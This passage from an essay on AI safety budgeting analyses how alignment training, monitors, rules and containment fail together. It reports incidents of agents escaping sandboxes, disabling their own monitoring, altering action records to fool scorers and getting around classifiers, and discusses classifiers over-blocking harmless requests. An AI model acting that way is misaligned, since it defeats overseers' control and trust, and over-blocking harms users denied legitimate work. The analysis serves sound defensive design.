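The number of failure modes that two techniques share is a poor guide to how often both will fail, because the table doesn't show how likely each failure mode is. The three cheap techniques share five failure modes, while debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalization. Suppose dangerous generalization has a 10% chance of occurring, each of the other four has a 0.1% chance, and the five are independent. Switching from the cheap techniques to debate and representation engineering then lowers the chance that a shared failure mode occurs from 10.4% to 10%, which is hardly worth paying for. If dangerous generalization instead has a 0.1% chance and each of the other four has a 10% chance, the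 same switch lowers it from 34% to 0.1%.

Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same cases. Under that condition, a "non-negligible" failure rate might be 2% for one technique and 90% for the other, and both could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 2% of cases.

Several of the conditions apply to a whole model or a whole period instead of varying from case to case. If a model starts feigning good behavior early in training, it may do so wherever it is used, which would weaken every technique vulnerable to that condition everywhere at once. Testing the previous model on a thousand cases would not reveal this. The joint miss rates measured on monitors come from that kind of test, so they probably leave out the causes that worry Dung and Mai most.

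The table lists conditions to ask about and gives a reason to doubt that three cheap alignment measures are worth three times what one costs.

### Causes that affect all three kinds of safeguard

Dung and Mai deliberately left monitoring and other external controls out of their analysis, though they consider these controls promising parts of a layered defense. Their question applies to these controls too. The five causes below are candidate shared causes of failure, and the incidents of 2026 provide evidence on several of them.

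#### A monitor from the same model family

Developers often use one model to monitor another from the same family. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models with the same developer or base architecture. If a flaw in shared training data makes both models treat a dangerous action as routine, the agent will take the action and the monitor will approve it, so the alignment and constraint measures will fail together.

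A monitor can also be too lenient because it is reviewing its own work, which is easier to fix. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested monitors on four collections of coding and tool-use actions. The monitors missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the actions appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented the same actions in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that an action came from the same model didn't cause the bias by itself. Starting a new conversation for each review should therefore remove much of this leniency, although it won't remove blind spots that come from shared training. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, so their results may understate how often a monitor misses problems in its own work.

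#### A model that conceals its aims

A model with aims it wanted to hide could behave well throughout training and testing, and later give its monitors innocent explanations for harmful actions. The monitors would be weakest in the cases where alignment training had failed. Containment depends less on the model's honesty, since a missing network connection stops honest and dishonest models alike. But a model trying to get out may look for gaps in the barrier that an accident would never expose.

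Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment showing how one fault in training can threaten all three kinds of safeguard. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test environment, attacked other simulated systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. The training was much worse than normal, so the experiment shows that a shared failure of this kind is possible but not how common it is.

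Training can also make a monitor less reliable. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused some runs to train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which some monitors rely on reading.

Evidence on how often models conceal their aims is mixed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reviews the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It reports that they tried to alter records of their own actions, mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Whatever the motive, altered records can mislead a monitor that relies on them.

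#### Unfamiliar tasks

People design training, rules and monitors around situations they anticipate, so a task outside that range can weaken all three. For example, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions on cloud tasks, which fell outside the situations it was designed for. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems, and Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had not indicated misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

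Long tasks can also cause alignment and constraint measures to fail together. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its existing tests had not captured the unwanted behavior of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 stopped an attack 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were off limits, but only 40% of the time when it took three more turns after the reminder. The reminder is a constraint, but it works only if the model's training makes it keep following the instruction, so both can fail during a long task.

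Impossible tasks seem especially dangerous. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test they were taking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

#### Shared infrastructure

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in that test apart from each other and from the internet, but the agents' environments all used the same internal service for installing software. The agents turned this service into a message board and a route to the outside. About 1,200 agents used the board during the week that Greenblatt studied. Having many separate environments added no protection, because one service connected them.

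A monitor can also depend on the system it monitors. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of their own work after reading routine instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. If an agent can edit its monitor, the monitor works only while the agent leaves it alone. Its miss rate could be low in tests but close to 100% when alignment has failed.

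#### One team's mistaken assumption

All four Claude incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models they had no internet access when they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. The false belief that the models were offline affected all three kinds of safeguard. The containment was open, and Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that the systems it attacked were real. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the monitor took the claim that everything was simulated as true and missed that incident.

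A monitor that checks the evidence without reading the agent's account of it might avoid sharing the agent's mistake. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized signs of a real system only about 1% of the time. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. Anthropic's auto mode classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch such behavior.

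Other assumptions failed in the same year. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some agents internet access intended only for reading, which they used to post on a German wiki.

A single decision can also disable several safeguards at once. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack without the protections its customers get or the monitors it used on most internal coding work. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in that test, and that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

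*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs separate checks at three stages, because each stage reveals information that the earlier ones lack. The first check compares the plan with the user's wishes and the rules, the second tests whether the agent's surroundings are as expected, and the third tracks the action as it happens. The argument is about safety in general, but separate checks would also help with several of these causes of shared failure. For example, a direct test of the network connection does not depend on assumptions about it in the prompt, the model or the monitor.

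### Turning causes into numbers

The scenario method is a simple way to include shared causes in the budget calculation. The developer sorts harmful cases into a few scenarios, estimates what share of cases belongs to each, and gives every safeguard a separate miss rate in each scenario. The joint miss rate is then

joint miss rate = sum over scenarios of (scenario's share of harmful cases) × (product of the layers' miss rates in that scenario).

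This is Littlewood and Miller's calculation for different methods, with a few scenarios in place of individual inputs. The multiplication comes before the averaging because averaging first would lose the information about which safeguards are weak at the same time.

The following numbers are invented, but they give the monitors (B and C), the rule layer (D) and containment (E) almost the same average miss rates as in the running example.

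| Scenario | Share of harmful cases | Monitor B or C | Rules D | Containment E | B, C and D all miss | B and E both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | 80% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| Unfamiliar task | 15% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0450 | 0.0150 |
| Concealed aims | 5% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0720 | 0.0300 |
| Weighted average | | 0.099 | 0.205 | 0.05 | 0.0105 | 0.0050 |

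Two monitors and the rules cost 6 units, the same as one monitor and containment. Multiplying the average miss rates gives 0.0020 for the first stack and 0.0050 for the second, which makes the first look better. The scenario method gives 0.0105 for the first stack, about five times as much, and leaves the second at 0.0050, so the developer should buy containment instead.

The second stack's result doesn't change because containment has the same miss rate in every scenario, including those where the monitor is weak. The first stack does very well on ordinary errors, which make up 80% of the harmful cases but only about 1% of those that get past all three layers. Nearly two thirds of the cases that get through come from unfamiliar tasks, and about a third from concealed aims.

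The result depends on containment working against a model that conceals its aims. If containment misses more than about 23% of those cases, rather than the assumed 5%, the two monitors and the rules are again the better use of the budget. The incidents of 2026 don't establish a miss rate for containment, but they make a rate well above 5% plausible for a capable model that is trying to escape.

#### Adding alignment training

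The method also covers alignment training, which prevents attempts rather than catching them. Suppose training leaves 5% of attempts in the ordinary scenario, 20% on unfamiliar tasks and 60% where the model conceals its aims. These figures are also invented, and they average to the running example's 10%. Training removes nine tenths of all attempts, but attempts with concealed aims make up 30% of those that remain, up from 5% before training. The monitor's miss rate on the remaining attempts rises from 10% to 28%, so the joint miss rate of training and one monitor is 0.028, instead of the 0.010 it would be if their failures were independent.

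This changes the best choice for a budget of 7 units. When only the two monitors were correlated, the best purchase was alignment training, one monitor and the rules. In these scenarios, that combination has a joint miss rate of 0.0083. One monitor and containment have a lower joint miss rate, 0.0050, and cost one unit less.

#### What the method leaves out

Multiplying miss rates within a scenario assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. The table implies a φ of 0.25 between the two monitors, well below the 0.43 measured on real ones. Raising φ to 0.43 within ordinary errors alone would increase the joint miss rate of the two monitors and the rules from 0.0105 to 0.0120. A developer could split the scenarios further, but would need a share and miss rates for each new one.

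If a developer doesn't know how failures overlap, they can conclude only that a stack's joint miss rate is no higher than its best layer's, which is 0.099 for the first stack and 0.05 for the second. Bensalem and colleagues use a related bound that doesn't require independence, but their design is safe only if every layer's guarantee holds, whereas a stack works if any one layer does.

The three scenarios also leave out the mistaken assumption. Suppose it defeats every layer in 1% of harmful cases. The joint miss rate of any stack is then at least 0.01, just as a shared cause sets a floor in the beta-factor model. One monitor plus containment would have a joint miss rate of about 0.015, and further layers could remove at most a third of that. The money for those layers would be better spent on checking the assumption.

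### Who could supply the weights

Past incidents are the obvious source for the scenario shares, or weights. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, or 57%, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. That percentage is not a sound weight for concealed aims, because METR collects only deliberate misbehavior, which excludes ordinary errors, and successful deceptions may never reach the catalogue. The catalogue also lacks a count of the tasks that agents completed without incident, which a developer would need to estimate how often each cause leads to harm.

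A developer can search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, quicker search had missed one of the four. Searches like this could help developers weight causes that leave visible traces. They are less convincing for concealed aims, because a Claude model reviewing Claude transcripts may have the same blind spots as the model that produced them.

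Counting incidents also isn't enough, because somebody has to determine what caused each one. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. That change would have moved the same incidents from one scenario to another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes some reporting processes as underdeveloped and notes that the European Union had asked for root-cause analysis without explaining how to do it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with access to the models and their training data.

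Expert judgment could fill some of the gaps, but asking several AI models for forecasts would add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Three such forecasters are equivalent to fewer than 1.3 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of judges.

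The choice in the example can be made without precise weights. In the table, unfamiliar tasks and concealed aims together make up 20% of harmful cases. If their three-to-one ratio holds, containment remains the better purchase until that combined share falls below about 4%. The risk estimate is much more sensitive to the weights, since halving the combined share nearly halves the first stack's joint miss rate.

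The weights also affect how good containment has to be. If concealed aims make up 5% of harmful cases, containment can miss up to 23% of those cases before the first stack does better. That limit falls to 18% if concealed aims make up 10% and the share of ordinary errors shrinks to match. Nobody can measure the share of concealed aims well yet, but a developer can have a capable model try to escape from a sealed test environment and count how often it succeeds. For the choice at 6 units, that test is probably worth more than a better estimate of the weights.

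## Diminishing returns and the costs of another layer

So far, the developer has bought each safeguard in full or not at all, but most safeguards can be funded at different levels. Another month of work on a monitor lowers its miss rate further, though usually by less than the month before. Each added layer also has drawbacks besides its price, mainly that it blocks some harmless work and uses computing power.

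### Spending within a layer

Shrinking returns are not always a reason to spread money around. Suppose each unit of spending cuts a layer's miss rate by the same percentage, so that the miss rate after spending x is e^(−kx), where a larger k means a faster fall. The absolute gains get smaller and smaller. But if two layers like this fail independently, their joint miss rate is

e^(−k₁x) × e^(−k₂y) = e^(−(k₁x + k₂y)),

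which is lowest when the whole budget goes to the layer with the larger k. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and a budget of 10, the faster layer alone leaves a joint miss rate of 0.0067. An even split leaves 0.011, and the slower layer alone leaves 0.018.

When layers fail independently, spreading pays only if the percentage reductions shrink too. The best split then follows from asking what happens when a developer moves a little money from one layer to the other. The joint miss rate is a product, so it falls if the money buys a larger percentage cut in one layer than it gives up in the other. At the best split, no such move helps, which means that

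−m₁′(x) / m₁(x) = −m₂′(y) / m₂(y),

where m′ is the change in a layer's miss rate per extra unit of spending. This is the equal-marginal-return rule: the last unit spent on each layer should buy the same percentage reduction.

Suppose two independent layers have miss rates of 1/(1 + x) and 1/√(1 + y), where x and y are the amounts spent on each from a budget of 10. The proportional reduction in the miss rate from a further unit of spending is about 1/(1 + x) for the first layer and 1/(2(1 + y)) for the second. The joint miss rate is lowest when these are equal, so 1 + x = 2(1 + y), which gives x = 7 and y = 3. The joint miss rate is then 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.0625, compared with 0.068 for an even split and 0.091 for spending everything on the first layer, the better of the two.

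Here, moving one unit from the best split in either direction raises the joint miss rate by less than 3%, so a developer who knows the two curves only roughly can still get close to it. The rule fails if percentage reductions grow with spending, because it then gives the worst split instead of the best.

Comparing layers by the percentage of harm they prevent works only when they are on the same route to harm. A 10% cut prevents more harm on a route where more harm gets through, so the last unit spent on each route should prevent the same amount of expected harm.

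#### Floors and correlation

A layer's miss rate may also have a floor that more spending can't lower. Suppose one layer's miss rate falls quickly but never below 5%, following 0.05 + 0.95e^(−x), while another layer improves half as fast and has no floor. With a budget of 10 units, the developer minimizes the joint miss rate by spending about 2.9 on the faster layer, which lowers its miss rate to 10%, and the rest on the slower one. This gives a joint miss rate of 0.29%, compared with 0.67% if the whole budget goes to the slower layer and 5.0% if it all goes to the faster one.

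Claude Code's auto mode classifier may be near a floor of this kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. More work on detecting dangerous commands would not fix those cases.

Correlation can favor either splitting the budget or concentrating it. Splitting becomes less attractive if two layers tend to miss the same cases. If two layers both improve exponentially at a rate of 0.5 and fail independently, spending 10 units leaves a joint miss rate of 0.0067 however the developer divides them. If their failures are correlated with a φ of 0.43, an even split leaves a joint miss rate of 0.039, nearly six times the rate from putting everything into one layer. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because the hard cases that make the layers fail together also slow each layer's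 improvement.

Differences in layers' strengths are a reason to split the budget between them, even when the miss rate on each type of case falls exponentially with spending. Suppose half of all harmful cases are long and half are short. One layer's miss rate falls at an exponential rate of 1 per unit spent on long cases and 0.2 on short ones, and another layer does the reverse. Spending 5 units on one layer leaves an overall miss rate of 0.19, nearly all from the cases that layer handles badly. Splitting the 5 units evenly between the two layers reduces the miss rate to 0.05.

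#### Start-up costs

A monitor has to be built before it can catch anything, and this set-up cost favors fewer layers. In the example with a budget of 10, if the weaker layer needs more than about 2.7 units of set-up spending, the developer does better to put everything into the stronger layer. With a budget of 20, the threshold rises to about 7.6, so a larger budget can justify more layers.

OscarD makes the same point about staffing. Returns may increase at small scales, so an organization with one researcher to assign might do best to have them work on a single layer. A large organization has to find enough useful work for its staff, and working on several layers lets it use microbiologists, programmers and policy specialists at once.

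### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known model of diminishing returns to security spending concerns the size of the budget instead of its division. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed it in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, set it out in full. An attack happens with probability p, succeeds with probability v under the current protections, and costs ℓ if it succeeds. Spending a further amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra unit lowers it by less. The organization chooses z to maximize

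(v − S(z, v)) × pℓ − z,

which is the expected loss prevented minus the money spent. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount is the point at which the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb studied two formulas for S. The first is v/(az + 1)^b, where a and b describe how productive the spending is. It includes both curves from the example above, where b is 1 and ½. The second is v^(az + 1), which falls exponentially. For both formulas, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the spending. For the curves in the example, the same calculation gives a smaller maximum of 25% when b is 1 and 19% when b is ½.

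If one of these formulas is right, an organization with an expected loss of $100 million should therefore spend at most $37 million more on preventing it. The limit doesn't always hold. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which presents a planning tool built on the model, mentions a later counterexample. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

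The weakest system isn't always the best place to spend. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) explains that, under the exponential formula, the best investment can be zero both when a system is already safe and when it is very vulnerable. In a very vulnerable system, each dollar makes too little difference. A developer might similarly find that a nearly useless filter isn't worth improving.

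In Callegaro and colleagues' version of the model, protection decays at a constant rate as security measures become obsolete, so an organization has to keep spending to maintain the same level of protection. Part of a safety budget therefore goes to maintaining existing layers, and every new layer increases that share. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) devote a section of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to using the model to decide how much to spend on controlling AI agents' actions.

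### Adding layers one at a time

Returns also shrink across layers. A new layer helps only with the cases that it catches and every existing layer misses. Adding other layers first can only reduce the number of such cases, so the gain from a particular layer never rises as the stack grows. This property is called submodularity, and the chance that at least one layer catches a harm has it whatever the correlations between the layers. Correlation affects only how fast the gains shrink. In Yang's tests, a rule layer and one model judge were equivalent to about two independent layers, while two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4.

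For diminishing returns to hold, adding a layer must not change what the others catch, and each layer must work by itself. An alarm and the person who answers it are useless separately, so adding the person helps more once the alarm is in place. A developer should count such a pair as one layer.

Submodularity limits how far a simple method, the greedy algorithm, can fall short of the best choice of layers. The algorithm starts with no layers and repeatedly adds whichever one catches the most of what still gets through. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if all layers cost the same, the resulting stack catches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best stack of the same size.

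The proof assumes the developer can afford k layers. At any step, adding all k layers of the best stack would close the whole gap between the current stack and the best one, so at least one of those layers must close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always less than 1/e. When prices differ, the developer divides each layer's gain by its price and needs extra steps to keep the guarantee, such as trying every affordable set of three layers as a starting point.

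The guarantee is a weak assurance of safety because it applies to the harm a stack catches, not the harm it lets through. If the best stack catches 99.9% of harmful cases, the greedy stack is guaranteed to catch only about 63%, so it could let through about 37% of them instead of 0.1%.

Choosing whichever layer catches the most remaining cases at each step can miss the best combination. For example, out of 100 harmful cases, layer P catches the first 50, layer Q catches the other 50, and layer R catches 30 from each half. A developer with the budget for two layers who chooses this way takes R first, because it catches 60. Adding P or Q then brings the total to 80. That is 80% of the best possible result, but 20 cases still get through, whereas P and Q together would catch all 100.

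The running example is less extreme. With a φ of 0.43 between the two monitors, greedy selection by gain per unit of cost finds the best stack for budgets of 4 and 7 units. With 6, 8, 9 or 10 units, the stack it picks has about twice the lowest achievable joint miss rate, though it still catches more than 99% as many cases as the best stack. The greedy method is useful mainly when there are too many combinations to check, or when a team can test only a few new layers at a time against the cases the current stack misses.

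### False alarms add up

If any layer can block an action, each new layer adds its own false alarms. For independent layers with false alarm rates f₁, f₂ and so on, the stack's false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

Three layers that each block 1% of harmless cases together block 2.97% if their false alarms are independent. Correlated layers have an advantage here because they tend to block the same harmless cases, which lowers the total, though never below 1%. Layers can also interfere with each other and block more than this calculation predicts, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which refused 83% of harmless requests.

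Even a low false alarm rate matters when harmful cases are rare. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three independent attack detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. The first detects 61.6% of attacks, two together detect 89.4%, and all three detect 95.2%. The combined false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75% and then 14.3%. If 2% of 10,000 events are attacks, a share the paper also uses, the third detector catches about 12 more attacks and raises about 440 more false alarms.

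A developer can avoid this increase by making every layer less sensitive, but then each one misses more. Suppose a monitor scores every action, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless actions and 3 for harmful ones. If the monitor may block 1% of harmless actions, it misses 25% of harmful ones. Three independent monitors with that setting would together miss only 1.6% of harmful actions, but would block about 3% of harmless ones. To keep that total at 1%, each monitor may block only about a third of a percent. Each then misses 39% of harmful actions, and together they miss 5.8%. The second and third monitors still help, but much less than the multiplication rule suggests if false alarms are ignored.

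Where to set the threshold depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. For a single detector with bell curves of equal width, Aljumaily and colleagues give the best threshold as

midpoint + (σ² / distance between centers) × ln(cost of false alarm × harmless share / (cost of miss × harmful share)),

where σ is the standard deviation and the midpoint lies halfway between the two centers. If 2% of actions are harmful and a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero and the threshold belongs at the midpoint. If misses cost more than that, the threshold should be lower.

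#### What a false alarm costs

The effects on users can be severe. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with unusually cautious classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's measured accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocked requests a "safety margin." The margin for cybersecurity includes some low-risk activities, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find, according to Anthropic's later description of the safeguards. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that stopped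 the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding requests.

A developer can also accept more false alarms so that it can release a model before a more precise classifier is ready. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. About two months later, a better classifier reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Users outside biology got the model sooner, but biologists had requests blocked that a more precise classifier would have allowed.

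How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens next. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually tries a safer approach, and Anthropic stops the agent and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that if its monitor flags a task running through the company's API, the task stops. A developer that makes false alarms less disruptive can use more sensitive monitors, which may lower the miss rate more than another layer would.

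### Cheap screens and expensive checks

Running every check on every case is expensive. It costs less to screen every case with a cheap check and send only the suspicious ones to a more thorough check, which makes the final decision. But this changes how the checks' mistakes combine.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful cases, independently of each other. If both examine every case and either can block it, a harmful case gets through only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time. If the first check screens cases and the second examines only those it flags, a harmful case gets through when either check misses it, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time.

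Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per case and forwards 5% of all cases to the careful check, which costs 20. Running both checks on every case costs 21 units per case, while using the cheap one as a screen costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. Screening also reduces false alarms. If the checks have independent false alarm rates of 5% and 1%, running both on every case blocks about 6% of harmless cases, while screening blocks 0.05%.

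In this example, the cheap check alone would miss 10% of harmful cases, while the pair misses 19%. But the careful check clears harmless cases that the cheap check forwards, so the developer can make the cheap check far more sensitive. If the cheap check forwards 15% of cases and misses only 1% of the harmful ones, the pair misses 10.9% at a cost of 4 units, which is almost as good as running the careful check on everything, at a fifth of the cost.

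Correlated misses do less harm when one model screens cases for a more careful check. If the careful check would have missed the same cases that slip past the screen, screening adds no misses. The pair's miss rate falls from 19% when misses are independent to 15% when φ is 0.43. Two similar models may therefore work reasonably well as a screen and follow-up check even if they work poorly as a stack.

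Auto mode's careful stage clears about 95% of the quick stage's false alarms, but it also wrongly clears about 11% of the real dangerous actions that reach it and 4% of the artificial data thefts. The two stages use almost the same instructions, so the careful one can reuse most of the quick one's computation.

Human reviewers can play the same role. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer with 90% accuracy on real attacks examines alerts from three detectors and can dismiss them. Increasing the share of alerts reviewed from 12% to 100% cuts the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. This assumes that the system acts automatically on every unreviewed alert. If it only logged those alerts, more review would catch more attacks.

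### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of a deployed safeguard. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

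The successor uses far less computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built it in three steps, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input, because attackers had learned to hide harmful answers behind innocent code words. This change used 50% more computing power. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which forwarded about 10% of conversations. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe of the model's internal activity.

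The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already done. In an example from the paper, a probe on an open model needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic.

In the table, compute use is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the model they protect. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

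| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single combined classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier as screen | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four because it has the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but the evidence for this is thin. If it were as vulnerable as the version that uses a small classifier as the screen, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The reduction in computing power is much clearer. The final system uses about a twenty-ninth as much as the earlier classifiers, with no sign that it is less robust.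 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The final system partly avoids the usual drawback of screening by averaging the scores of the probe and the careful classifier, so neither can clear a forwarded case alone. The averaging works well because the two differ. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all three learned from similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same conversations they used to compare the pairs, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

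This example suggests that the curve relating spending to miss rate is not fixed. Over about a year, redesigning the system saved far more than any reallocation along the old curve could have. A developer with an expensive safeguard should check whether a cheaper design exists before dropping another layer to pay for it.

Other published figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some recent launches, a model that reasons about the company's safety rules used up to 16% of all computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers that miss little to select what the reasoning model reviews. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the internal activity of two of the models, and it runs its other real-time checks only on certain conversations.

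### Saving expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

Screening reserves careful checks for suspicious cases. A developer can also reserve expensive safeguards for tasks that would do the most damage if they went wrong, even when nothing looks suspicious. Such safeguards might include several independent reviews, a slower and more thoroughly tested model, or an isolated environment.

The main argument for reserving full protection for the tasks that need it is that this costs much less than protecting everything. If a fully protected task costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, a company with competitors cannot afford to protect every task. But if only one task in a thousand needs that protection, total costs rise by about 10%.

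Dangerous tasks are hard to identify. Suppose ordinary safeguards miss 5% of harmful cases and expensive ones miss 0.05%, and the developer uses the expensive ones on the tasks it identifies as dangerous. If those tasks account for 95% of the potential harm, the overall miss rate, weighted by harm, is about 0.3%. About 84% of the remaining risk comes from dangerous tasks the developer failed to identify. More money should then go to improving identification, since even perfect protection for the identified tasks would remove only the other 16%.

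Sometimes a developer can arrange the work to make sorting easy. A company that gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account doesn't have to check every employee's work for theft. Likewise, a developer could let only a few closely watched agents change production systems, and have every other agent submit requests to them.

Auto mode sorts tasks with fixed rules. Reading files skips the classifier because it changes nothing, and editing files inside the user's project skips it because the edits are easy to undo. Users had been sorting tasks themselves, often badly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. Anthropic sets the broadest rules aside in auto mode because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

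OpenAI varies its safeguards partly by user. Its Astra model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, and OpenAI gives the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers first. This spares most users some false alarms, but it depends on the company judging accounts correctly.

Human attention is probably the safeguard that benefits most from selective use. In Anthropic's study of auto mode, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, which suggests that asking people to review everything makes them worse at catching what matters. Real users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans differ from single actions in ways other than frequency, so this gap doesn't prove that fewer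 requests would make people more careful. Even with auto mode running, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

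## Choosing when effectiveness is uncertain

The running example uses a single number for each miss rate and correlation. A real developer has only estimates, often from a few dozen cases, and the best purchase can depend on how wrong those estimates are.

### What testing can show

Suppose a safeguard stops every harmful case in a test. Its miss rate may still be above zero, because a safeguard that misses a share m of cases has a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ of getting through n tests without a miss. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, a developer needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

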